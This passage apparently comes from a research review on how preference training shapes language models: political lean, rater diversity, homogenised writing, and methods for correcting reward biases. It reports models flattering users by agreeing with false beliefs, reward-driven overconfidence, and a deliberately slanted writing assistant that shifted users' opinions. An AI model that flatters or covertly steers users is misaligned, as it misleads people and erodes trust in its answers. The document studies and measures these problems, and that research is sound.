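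Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations. Explicitly political content made up about 2 per cent of one training set and less than 1 per cent of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. They then trained a simple model that uses only short sequences of words, to check whether true statements and left-leaning ones shared patterns of wording. Its lean resembled that of the larger models only on the everyday facts. The cause remains unknown. It may lie partly in the test itself, since a language model wrote all the political statements and may have made one side's more convincing.

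A reward model's bias does not always carry over to the chat model it is used to train. Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and gave them to the reward model used to train the chat model Starling. Its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.85 with American opinion in a 2023 Gallup poll. But Starling itself ranked countries much as its base model did. The researchers attribute this to such questions rarely coming up during preference training.

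### Who the raters are

A different group of raters can rank a different model first. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models and rate their answers. They asked participants to hold two thirds of their conversations about their values or a controversial subject.

The models' ranking depended on where participants came from and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, while one Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Some models did well on controversial subjects but worse on everyday requests. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite among the four or so on offer.

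Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When the group was 100 white Americans rather than a representative 100, the average rating across the whole American sample was if anything higher, but non-white participants were worse off.

These differences are not purely political, because the models also differed in quality and style, and the main analysis did not compare supporters of different parties. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) made that comparison on a different task, in which American raters labelled content related to LGBTQ+ news. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either group did with Republicans, and political leaning affected disagreement more than the raters' sexual orientation did. Models fine-tuned on each group's labels differed in the same way, though less than the raters did.

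Raters may also discourage neutrality. In PRISM, phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered an answer's rating, and refusals lowered it more. A developer who wants a model to stay out of political arguments may therefore have to go against raters' preferences.

Companies usually instruct raters through written guidelines, which makes it hard to tell whose politics a model has learned. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority of their own, for instance as members of the public. If raters only extend the designers' judgment, a political lean in their choices may be the company's. If they have their own authority, there is little reason to drop them for disagreeing with the designers. The article calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters' judgments.

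### What raters never get to choose

Even a perfectly representative group of raters can only choose among the answers on offer. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests. Some sets of answers contrasted traditional or religious values with secular ones, and others contrasted an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival" values) with one on personal autonomy ("self-expression"). Preferences varied widely within every country and were, on average, close to the middle.

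The 21 models tested were far more alike. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. On average, a set of four answers from the same model included a traditional one 15 per cent of the time and one expressing survival values 30 per cent of the time.

The range of answers being compared limits what preference training can learn. In one study, researchers had an LLM judge consistently choose whichever answer better expressed a given value, such as traditional values, and then fine-tuned models on those choices. With ordinary sets of answers, the tuned models expressed the value barely more than the originals did. When a model had been told to make each set represent diverse values, the tuned models expressed the value better than the originals in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.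 Bhatia and colleagues saw a similar contrast with DPO. Training on UltraFeedback raised the share of supportive answers on immigration by 2 percentage points, while training on pairs of answers that took opposing positions raised it by 53.

The models' knowledge therefore includes the missing views. Yao (2026) found something similar in *More Is Not More*, which tested seven chat models on 100 open-ended questions from real users. Telling a model in one sentence that it was, for example, an elementary school teacher made its opinions more varied, and on most models this produced more than half the gain from a full biography. Making the sampling more random had almost no effect, and neither did a general instruction to consider diverse perspectives. Yao did not test models before and after preference training, so the results do not show what narrowed their default opinions. The more varied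 opinions also may not match those of real teachers.

### Is the lean an artefact?

Röttger and colleagues argued in 2024 that questionnaires are a poor guide to what users see, because few people ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly disagree". Most studies using the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire, had forced models to pick an option. The answers changed when the researchers stopped forcing a choice, forced it in a different way, paraphrased the statements or let models write freely. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held up under different prompt formats and orders of options, but they also left open whether the lean would appear in ordinary conversation.

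IssueBench, released in 2025 by Röttger and colleagues, combines 212 political issues with about 3,900 templates for writing requests, such as a request for a blog post, all based on real conversations. The ten models they tested consistently favoured one side on many issues, usually the same side as one another. On the issues where the researchers could compare the models with American voters, all ten models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

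In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Democrats also perceived a left-wing slant, which makes the result harder to explain as Republicans seeing bias in fair answers. People saw less slant when the researchers instructed models to be neutral.

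Neither result shows that the answers were wrong. If supporters of one party are more likely to reject a well-established finding, an accurate answer will look partisan, and moving it towards the middle would make it less accurate. This is a good reason for a model to lean one way on whether humans are warming the climate, but not on how much a government should spend to prevent the warming or on the death penalty, because people who accept the same facts still disagree about those questions.

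The middle also depends on whose opinions define it. An answer halfway between America's two main parties may be far from the centre in Jordan or Brazil. Santurkar and colleagues warn against making a match with public opinion a target, since a model that matched it perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices.

### How developers and the US government define neutrality

Developers now mostly test how a model handles political requests instead of placing it on a left-right scale. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political viewpoints and with different degrees of emotion. An LLM judge checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Inflaming the user's view involves a form of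 mirroring, since the model agrees with the view and then expresses it more strongly.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias on this test than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That share is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles political ones.

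Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests on opposing political sides, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and another for an essay defending a Republican one. An LLM judge checks whether the model helps equally well with both. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 per cent of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97 per cent, GPT-5 in 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 per cent.

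Claude was the main judge in Anthropic's test for political lean, so Anthropic's model partly graded itself, though it did not get the top score. A model that argued equally well for whichever side the user favoured could get full marks, so the test can detect a lean but not whether a model mirrors the user's views. Anthropic separately checks whether answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses. It has also said that it trains Claude to express written character traits, including balance on political questions, so guidelines influence the model directly, alongside raters' choices.

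A US executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars them from favouring "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example.

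The second principle bars developers from *intentionally* building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so the rule is easiest to apply to written guidelines. It is much harder to apply to political leans like those in *Value Drifts*, which came from example answers that nobody had chosen for their politics.

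## Effects on people's writing and opinions

People who write with a chat model's help tend to produce more similar texts, though the measured effects are often small. A model that argues for one side can also change its users' opinions. Most studies test only finished chat models, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from preference training. The main exception compared a base model with a tuned one and found that only the tuned one made essays detectably more alike.

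### Essays written with a base model and a tuned model

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced freelance writers to write short opinion essays on ten questions, such as whether schools should teach mindfulness. Each writer completed one to three sets of three essays, writing one alone, one with davinci and one with text-davinci-003, in random order and on different topics. Santurkar and colleagues compared the same two OpenAI models, the first a base model and the second a finished one, with American opinion. The experiment produced ten essays per topic in each condition, 300 in all.

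Writers who had a model's help could press a key to see five possible continuations of their draft, then accept, edit or ignore them. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay, but asked about nine times and accepted one about 70 per cent of the time with either model. According to keystroke logs, davinci wrote 36 per cent of the average essay and text-davinci-003, the tuned model, wrote 32 per cent, so heavier use can't explain why the tuned model had more effect.

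The researchers measured how much each essay's wording overlapped, on average, with the other nine on the same topic. They also had GPT-3.5 reduce each essay to its main points, about seven on average, and grouped similar points to count the distinct ones.

| Measure | Alone | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of whole essays | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
| Similarity of main points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
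| Main points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Five-word phrases that repeated an earlier one | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

The tuned model raised both similarity scores by about 8 per cent. Padmakumar and He tried four cut-offs for how alike two points must be to count as the same. At all four, the share of distinct points was 3 to 6 percentage points lower with the tuned model than without help. Many of the repeated phrases restated the question. One of these, "selfish to pursue risky sports", appeared 11 times. A small check of essay quality found no clear difference between the conditions.

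The tuned model's results differed significantly from those of the base model and of people writing alone, on both similarity and distinct points. The base model's results did not differ significantly from those of people writing alone. The similarity tests probably overstate the certainty, because each essay's score depends on the other nine essays, so the scores are not independent. Results also varied by topic, and the tuned model's essays had the highest median similarity of main points on seven of the ten topics.

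The keystroke log also let the researchers separate what each person wrote from what the model wrote. People's own phrasing was about as varied with either model as when they wrote alone, and the points they contributed were no more alike with the tuned model than with the base model. But the tuned model's own contributions were more alike than the base model's. The five continuations it offered at a time were also less varied, with an average similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for the base model. Within one sitting, people's texts seem to have become less varied because they accepted the model's suggestions, not because they started to write like the model.

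Essays written with either model contained slightly fewer distinct grammatical patterns than essays people wrote without a model, so even a model that has never learned from raters can make people's sentences a little more uniform.

### How much preference training explains

If the averages are taken at face value, most of the effect comes from whatever differs between the two models. The similarity of main points rose by 0.012 with the tuned model and by 0.004 with the base model, so about a third of the increase appeared without any tuning. For whole essays the share was a fifth. When Padmakumar and He compared meaning instead of shared words, the share was just under a third for whole essays and zero for main points. These fractions are rough because there were only 38 writers, and the base model may have had some effect even though none was significant.

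Preference training is only one of the differences between the models. OpenAI's published recipe for InstructGPT also included SFT, which can narrow a model's output on its own. Pre-training may also have differed, since text-davinci-003 is a later model than davinci. The experiment did not test any versions from between these stages.

Other comparisons of base and finished models also fail to isolate the effect of preference training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that davinci-002, a different base model from the one in the essay experiment, matched human style unusually well. The paper suggests that this is because the model had no RLHF, no instruction tuning and no training on text from earlier language models, but it cannot separate the effects of the three. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared finished models with their own base versions, which removes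 differences in pre-training. Given the same prompt, the finished models wrote less varied stories by every measure, but this comparison still combines the effects of SFT and preference training.

The open models that Fortier and colleagues followed already gave similar answers after SFT, and preference training made them only a little more similar. If text-davinci-003 developed in the same way, most of the narrowing that reached the essays came from SFT. Nobody can check this without OpenAI's intermediate versions, but researchers could repeat the experiment with the SFT and preference-trained versions of OLMo 3 or Tülu 3.

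### Better texts that are more alike

Finished chat models can improve each person's text while making the texts as a group less varied. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from 2024. Doshi and Hauser found that evaluators judged individual stories more creative when writers had story ideas from an AI, but the stories were also more alike, which a writer who sees only their own story can't notice. Anderson and colleagues found that different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT.

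Convergence may also favour some cultures over others. Li and colleagues cite evidence that AI help moves culturally distinctive writing towards the styles that the model represents most strongly. Agarwal and colleagues examined this concern in 2025 with Indian and American writers. In that case, some writers' styles would change much more than others'.

A more recent experiment tested assistants that comment on a draft instead of continuing it. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed essays from 247 people, who each spent about five minutes on an argumentative piece and five on a creative one. Some worked alone, and some had either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 as an assistant, which gave feedback of at most 50 words at a time. The average similarity between people's ideas was 0.735 for those working alone and 0.748 for those with one assistant.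 This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.033) but small. It suggests that advice alone can make people's ideas more alike.

Essay quality rose by a third of a point on a five-point scale. But GPT-5.2 graded the essays and was also one of the assistants, so it may have given higher grades to essays that followed its own kind of advice. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human raters on a subset of 83 essays.

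Automated respondents may also have weakened the comparison with people working alone. Kumar and colleagues had to exclude 41 per cent of their recruits, probably because many were automated. If any remained in the group without an assistant, some of that group's writing would have been machine-written, hiding part of the assistant's effect.

### Less varied in some ways, more varied in others

A rewrite by a model can make essays more uniform in one respect and less uniform in another. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, took 1,375 student essays on two topics and had GPT-5-mini rewrite each one with three different prompts. The first just asked it to improve the essay. The second asked it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and improve the logic between paragraphs, and the third let it rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then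 scored every version on several features. The table shows how rewriting changed the variance of the scores, a measure of how much the essays differ from one another.

| Feature | "Improve this essay" | Specific instructions | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connection between parts | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
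| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |

Logical connection changed the most, but this change is arguably the least worrying. After the first prompt, the weakest third of essays rose from an average of 2.1 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, while the strongest third rose from 3.5 to 4.1. The essays became more uniform because the poorly connected ones caught up, which is what a writing teacher would want. The narrower spread of scores does not show that the students' ideas converged, since two essays with the same score can argue for different things.

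The results for depth of argument are more informative because the same model narrowed the spread with a vague prompt and widened it with a specific one. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that narrowing depends on how people use a model and is not intrinsic to AI. That goes a little too far, since all three prompts reduced the variance of logical connection and structure. Students also took no part in the rewriting, and they might reject half of a new version or accept all of it.

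### Where people put the variety back

People can restore some of the variety, and their stage in the process seems to matter more than how much they write. Li and colleagues tested this by passing each story along a chain of contributors. One planned the story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. The study covered 427 stories and 333 people. Human judges rated stories from AI-only chains as more creative than those from human-only chains, but the AI-only stories scored lower on a measure of how much they differed in meaning.

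The researchers then had people fill one role in a chain of AI agents. When people did the planning, the stories were more varied and as creative as the AI's, and the added variety survived the later AI stages. When people did the revising, the stories were also more varied but less creative. People who wrote the draft from an AI's plan, or only reviewed it, added much less variety. One likely reason is that the AI agents tended to keep and elaborate what they received, whereas people more often removed or transformed it. The later AI stages therefore preserve an unusual plan, while a person who drafts from an AI's plan starts with a conventional idea.

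Incentives also affect how varied people's writing is when they work with AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people edited the model's text and asked for changes, which made their final submissions noticeably more varied than the model's own output. People rewarded for originality used less of the AI's text and submitted even more varied work, though it was still less varied than the work of people writing alone. The effect of the reward was not statistically significant in the smaller of the two studies. The extra variety came with somewhat lower technical quality.

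Kumar and colleagues gave writers two assistants instead of one, GPT-5.2 and Claude, with different roles such as questioning the argument and checking the evidence. The similarity between writers' ideas was 0.737, almost the same as for people working alone. But the difference between one assistant and two was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), so the experiment does not establish that two are better. Any benefit could come from the second model or the specialised roles, since the researchers changed both at once. Writers with two assistants also more often said they felt overwhelmed or confused.

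### Changes in published writing

Outside experiments, the clearest sign of chat models in people's writing is a change in vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues examined millions of biomedical abstracts and found that the use of a small set of words, including "delve", rose sharply in 2023 and 2024 (reported in Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*). More frequent use of a few words does not by itself show that writing has become less varied overall.

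Kosch and colleagues looked for such a loss in the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026, and did not find one. Their main measure of varied vocabulary rose by 19 per cent between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. Papers also became harder to read and used longer words, but this change began in about 2021 or 2022, before the 2024 conference, which was the first whose authors could have made wide use of chat models.

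The vocabulary measure is limited as evidence against convergence because it describes variety within each paper. If every author adopted the same rich vocabulary, each paper would look more varied while the papers became more alike. A better test is the share of four-word phrases that appear in more than one paper. In equal-sized samples from each year, this share stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 per cent in the decade before 2021. It was 0.42 to 0.45 per cent from 2021 to 2025, then fell back to 0.39 per cent in 2026. Chat models can't have started the rise, and it ended in 2026, when their use was probably most common.

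A modest effect could still be hard to detect in such a large collection. Kosch and colleagues cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that up to 22 per cent of computer science papers showed signs of editing by a language model in late 2024. At that rate, a model would have edited both papers in only about one pair in twenty. The conference also grew quickly, attracted new authors and turned towards AI as a subject, any of which could change its prose. Shared phrases are also weak evidence that researchers' ideas are becoming more alike. Kosch and colleagues note that Sourati and colleagues did find more uniform writing in 880,000 texts from many fields, so the result for one conference may not apply elsewhere.

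### From borrowed arguments to changed opinions

Writing assistants supply arguments as well as wording. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the median essay took about 40 per cent of its main points from the model, although writers were asked for their own opinions. The researchers did not check whether the writers believed the points they took from the model.

In a 2023 experiment that Kosch and colleagues summarise, Jakesch and colleagues gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate about social media's effect on society. The assistant shifted what people wrote and what they later said they believed, even though it appeared to be helping them express their own opinions.

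The researchers chose the assistant's slant, so the result doesn't show where a model's views come from. Preference training would have this effect on users only if it first gave the model a lean and the lean then showed up in ordinary writing help. The evidence for the first step is mixed, because SFT often shaped the positions of the open models in *Value Drifts* more than preference training did. The second step is also uncertain, because a model's default lean may be milder than one researchers build in deliberately, and users can ask for the opposing view.

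An assistant with a fixed lean would affect public opinion differently from a sycophantic one. Suppose 50 of 100 people support rent control and 50 oppose it. An assistant that always favours rent control might persuade five opponents, making the split 55–45. If millions of people use the same assistant, those shifts would all go in the same direction. A sycophantic assistant would leave the split at 50–50, but both groups might become surer of themselves. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts suggest that sycophancy can have this effect.

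### Whether the effects last

Most of these experiments end when people stop using the assistant. Padmakumar and He found no sign that people's own writing changed, but they only examined text from the same session and warn that repeated use could have a different effect. Kumar and colleagues did not ask their writers for another essay without an assistant. They tested lasting effects in a separate mathematics experiment, where people who had worked with an AI tutor later got 59 per cent of problems right on their own, compared with 42 per cent for people who had received no help. This shows that people can retain something from working with an assistant, but the test came only minutes later and measured skill, not variety.

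The shift in beliefs that Jakesch and colleagues found also outlasted the writing task. To show that it persists in daily life, researchers would have to ask the same people again weeks later.

There is some evidence that word choices typical of chat models can spread into people's speech. According to Kosch and colleagues, Yakura and colleagues found that words typical of ChatGPT became more common in spontaneous academic conversation on podcasts after its release. Yakura and colleagues compared the actual trend with an estimate of the trend without ChatGPT. Speakers may have picked up the words from using a chatbot, from reading AI-assisted text or from one another. Their exposure was ongoing, so the finding does not show what would happen if people stopped using these models.

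Some writing habits fade even while the models remain in use. In CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Authors may have started avoiding it once it became known as a sign of AI writing, or newer models may use it less. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026.

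## Ways to correct the bias, and what they leave behind

Developers can try to correct a model's biases by changing its training data, its reward or the prompts it receives. Many corrections reduce the behaviour they target, but researchers seldom check what else changes. Sycophancy is harder to correct than a bias toward long answers, because agreeing with the user is often right.

### Changing the examples

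An early correction used training examples to teach models that the truth does not depend on what the user thinks. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that Google's PaLM models would accept a user's wrong sum even when they could identify it as wrong. The researchers took public language tasks with known answers and added a user's opinion. For example, a user might say that a film review is positive and ask whether the model agrees. The training answer is the correct one, whatever the user said.

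Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, report that this fine-tuning reduced sycophancy by an average of 20 per cent on questions about language research, but did not reduce it on questions about politics or philosophy. The models may have learned to ignore opinions only in questions that resembled the training tasks.

Another option is to rebalance the preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and giving more weight to comparisons where the user needs correcting. Suppose 90 per cent of comparisons involve a true claim, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 60 per cent of them. In the other 10 per cent the claim is false, and raters choose the agreeing answer 40 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 58 per cent of all comparisons, and a reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false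 ones learns to score it 0.32 higher everywhere. If the true-claim and false-claim comparisons have equal total weight, agreement wins half the time and the model learns to score it no higher than disagreement.

However, this reward model would also stop rewarding agreement with true claims. Rebalancing removes a misleading shortcut, but the reward model still has to learn which claims are true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

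Corrections to preference data may also come too late. Yang and colleagues found that open models were already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning. They recommend selecting and correcting data from pre-training onwards, but did not test this.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the data alone and correcting the reward. When a prompt conveys a false belief, they subtract a penalty from every answer that agrees with it:

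r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y)

A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. The size of the penalty is

λ(x) = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)}

where m₁ and m₀ are again the averages of e^(βr) among the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. If every agreeing answer earns 0.41 more than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.41, which cancels the advantage exactly.

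When rewards vary within each group, the penalty depends on the optimisation strength, β. In the earlier example, where one correction in a hundred earns an unusually high reward, the penalty is 0.83 at β = 1. At β = 5 it is zero, because ordinary training already reduces agreement.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty is the smallest correction that works. Of all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model does, it produces the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training. The penalty moves probability from agreeing answers to correcting ones without changing the relative probabilities within either group, so training can still teach the model to prefer a clear correction to a muddled one.

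The penalty only prevents an increase in sycophancy, so even a perfect one would not undo the sycophancy that a model such as OLMo 3 already had by the end of SFT.

The penalty would also be hard to apply. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value for all prompts with false beliefs, which prevents an increase only on average. Both versions need a way to recognise false beliefs and detect agreement. Agreement can be implicit, for example when an answer mentions only the facts that suit the user, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The researchers have not trained a model with the penalty, so its effect on the quality of answers is unknown.

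### Penalising sycophancy with a probe

Papadatos and Freedman tested a related penalty. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, to recognise sycophantic answers from the activations inside a reward model. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score, S, from the reward:

r_new = r − λS

They chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward between answers to the same prompt.

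For the test, a chat model gave feedback on 300 poems. The user said they really liked the poem, really disliked it, or gave no opinion. For each stated opinion, GPT-4 judged how often the feedback was more positive than with no opinion. The *positivity gap* is the difference between these two rates. It would be near zero if the model ignored the user's opinion and 100 points if the model followed it completely.

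The researchers used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 answers. As N increased, the gap grew with the original reward but shrank with the penalty.

Shapira and colleagues see Papadatos and Freedman's result as support for using a single penalty on all prompts, but it doesn't directly test their formula, because liking a poem isn't a false belief and Papadatos and Freedman set λ by a rule of thumb. Papadatos and Freedman also didn't train a chat model on the new reward or measure whether the feedback remained useful, and a model could reduce the gap by giving everyone the same bland review.

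Changing the activations of the chat model itself has given inconsistent results. Papadatos and Freedman describe experiments by Rimsky and colleagues on two Llama 2 chat models, in which adding a "sycophancy" direction reduced sycophancy, as did subtracting it.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues removed information from the reward model instead of adding a penalty. To find the direction that represents length, they averaged the reward model's activations for wordy answers and for concise ones, then took the difference. Call this direction p, scaled to length 1, and let h be the activations for a new answer. The correction is

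h_new = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures the component of the activations in the length direction. When α is 1, the formula removes that component completely. The reward model then calculates its score from what remains.

The correction worked well for length. In the older DeBERTa reward model, it cut the correlation between length and reward on a broad benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. It also reduced the penalty that newer reward models gave to correct but wordy answers in mathematics. Using the corrected reward models to choose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem raised average accuracy slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

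The method also reduced the bias against hedged answers. After the correction, all five reward models tended to prefer a direct answer on questions they ranked correctly and a hedged one on questions they ranked incorrectly. In three of the five, the method also removed a preference for options in certain positions in a list.

The right strength of correction depends on the model. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred confidence labels and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because those directions also carried useful information about confidence.

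Overall accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent when the researchers applied all the corrections together. They conclude that the loss is not significant, but their test allowed a drop of up to five points, about the difference between the first and fifth models on the public leaderboard.

The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The signal for agreeing with the user apparently overlaps with signals the reward model needs to judge answers.

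This is consistent with the poem experiment, because Papadatos and Freedman measured only whether feedback followed the user's taste. They did not test whether a user who was right could still get agreement. A linear correction may reduce agreement in general without distinguishing deserved agreement from flattery.

### When one bias replaces another

Even a correction that removes the bias it targets can make another bias worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. To show it, they trained a small chat model, Llama 3.2 3B, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels, including zero. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

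| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The penalty made the model more confident but made its confidence less informative. Training without the penalty left all three measures of confidence and accuracy unchanged, so preference training alone did not cause these effects.

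Two common checks would not have revealed the problem. Neither accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge nor the rate of sycophancy changed by a statistically significant amount.

Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as optimisation shifting from length to confidence, which reward models also score highly. That is plausible, but a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" also adds length, so a length penalty would discourage it even if the reward model did not favour confidence. Repeating the experiment with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence would separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, a developer who checked only length would have judged the correction successful.

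Length is also linked to sycophancy. Eight chat models gave 14,375 answers to Reddit users whom the community had judged at fault. The answers that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although it had no clear effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

### Why tests on fixed data cannot detect it

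Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. But training changes which answers a chat model writes, and the result depends on what the model wrote before training.

Suppose a model can give a long careful answer, a short careful answer or a short overconfident one, and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 0.3. A correction subtracts 1 from the score of any long answer, so the scores become 0, 0 and 0.3. One starting model gives the overconfident answer 1 per cent of the time, and another gives it 30 per cent of the time. Both split the rest of their answers evenly between the two careful ones.

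After training at β = 5 with the corrected reward, the first model is overconfident 4 per cent of the time and the second 66 per cent. Without the correction, both figures would have stayed below 3 per cent, because both models would have given the long, careful answer almost every time. The correction therefore raises overconfidence only slightly in the first model but greatly in the second, even though any test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers gives the same result for both.

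Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases with the same reward, correction and test data, but different starting models. The correction improves the trained model in two cases and makes it worse in the other two, and in one case of each pair it also introduces a new bias. No score calculated from the test data can distinguish the four cases, even if it uses the true quality of every answer. Correcting several biases at once doesn't solve the problem if researchers still test the result only on fixed data.

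In one test, a published correction for length reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across answers to many prompts. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

Researchers can check whether a correction has replaced one bias with another by comparing answers from models trained with and without it, and by measuring other biases as well as the target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two starting models from different families. Best-of-N sampling can substitute for full training and takes less compute. These checks can't rule out a shift to a bias they don't measure.

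They surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reports enough to rule out substitution. In five, the quality of answers fell in at least one setting. One of these is the method of removing directions by Fein and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the survey's, though it still improved answers with four of the five reward models. Another 12 works report better answers after optimisation but not what happened to other biases, and the remaining 13 do not measure the quality of optimised answers.

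### Restoring variety

Verbalized sampling, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in a paper of the same name, restores some variety by changing only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The most typical response to a request for one joke is the joke the model is most likely to produce, whereas the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes contains several different ones. In their creative writing tests, the method made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly. However, the model has to write several answers when the user may need only one, and users who ask in the usual way still get the narrower range of responses.

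Other methods change training. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* replaces the usual penalty for drifting from the original model with a term that rewards spread-out probabilities. In the simplest case, the probability of an answer becomes proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, so the model matches the raters' preferences instead of exaggerating them. Three jokes with rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 then appear 27, 33 and 40 per cent of the time, whereas under the standard objective at β = 10 the best one appeared 87 per cent of the time.

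This would also stop training from turning a 60–40 preference for a false answer into near-certainty, but the model would still give the false answer 60 per cent of the time. On a factual question, developers want the correct answer every time. The extra term would give some probability to nonsense if it covered all possible text, so a practical version has to limit it to plausible answers.

Developers can also build preference pairs that favour variety, by marking a good but unusual answer as preferred and a poor but common one as rejected. This encourages variety only among answers that the reward model scores highly, so it inherits that model's mistakes.

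### Several viewpoints in place of one average

When raters disagree, training on a single reward for all of them favours the answer that offends the fewest people. One alternative is to train on answers that express different values, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* did, so that a model can learn to express each of them. Another is to learn a separate reward for each user or group, so that each gets the kind of joke they like, whether puns or dry humour.

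The same tailoring can make a model more sycophantic. People who believe they use only ten per cent of their brains may prefer answers that agree, and a reward fitted to that group would train the model to confirm the myth for them and correct it for everyone else. A developer can't avoid this just by separating political questions from factual ones, because policy arguments often rest on factual claims.

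Profiles increase inappropriate agreement even without such training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an effect in all 14 models they tested, ranging from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Personalisation therefore need not reduce accuracy much. The average effect fell from 7.0 points to 3.9 when a long technical conversation came between the profile and the question. The researchers suggest summarising profiles differently, or withholding them when a task calls for correction, but they tested neither safeguard. To withhold profiles, a service would have to recognise such tasks before answering.

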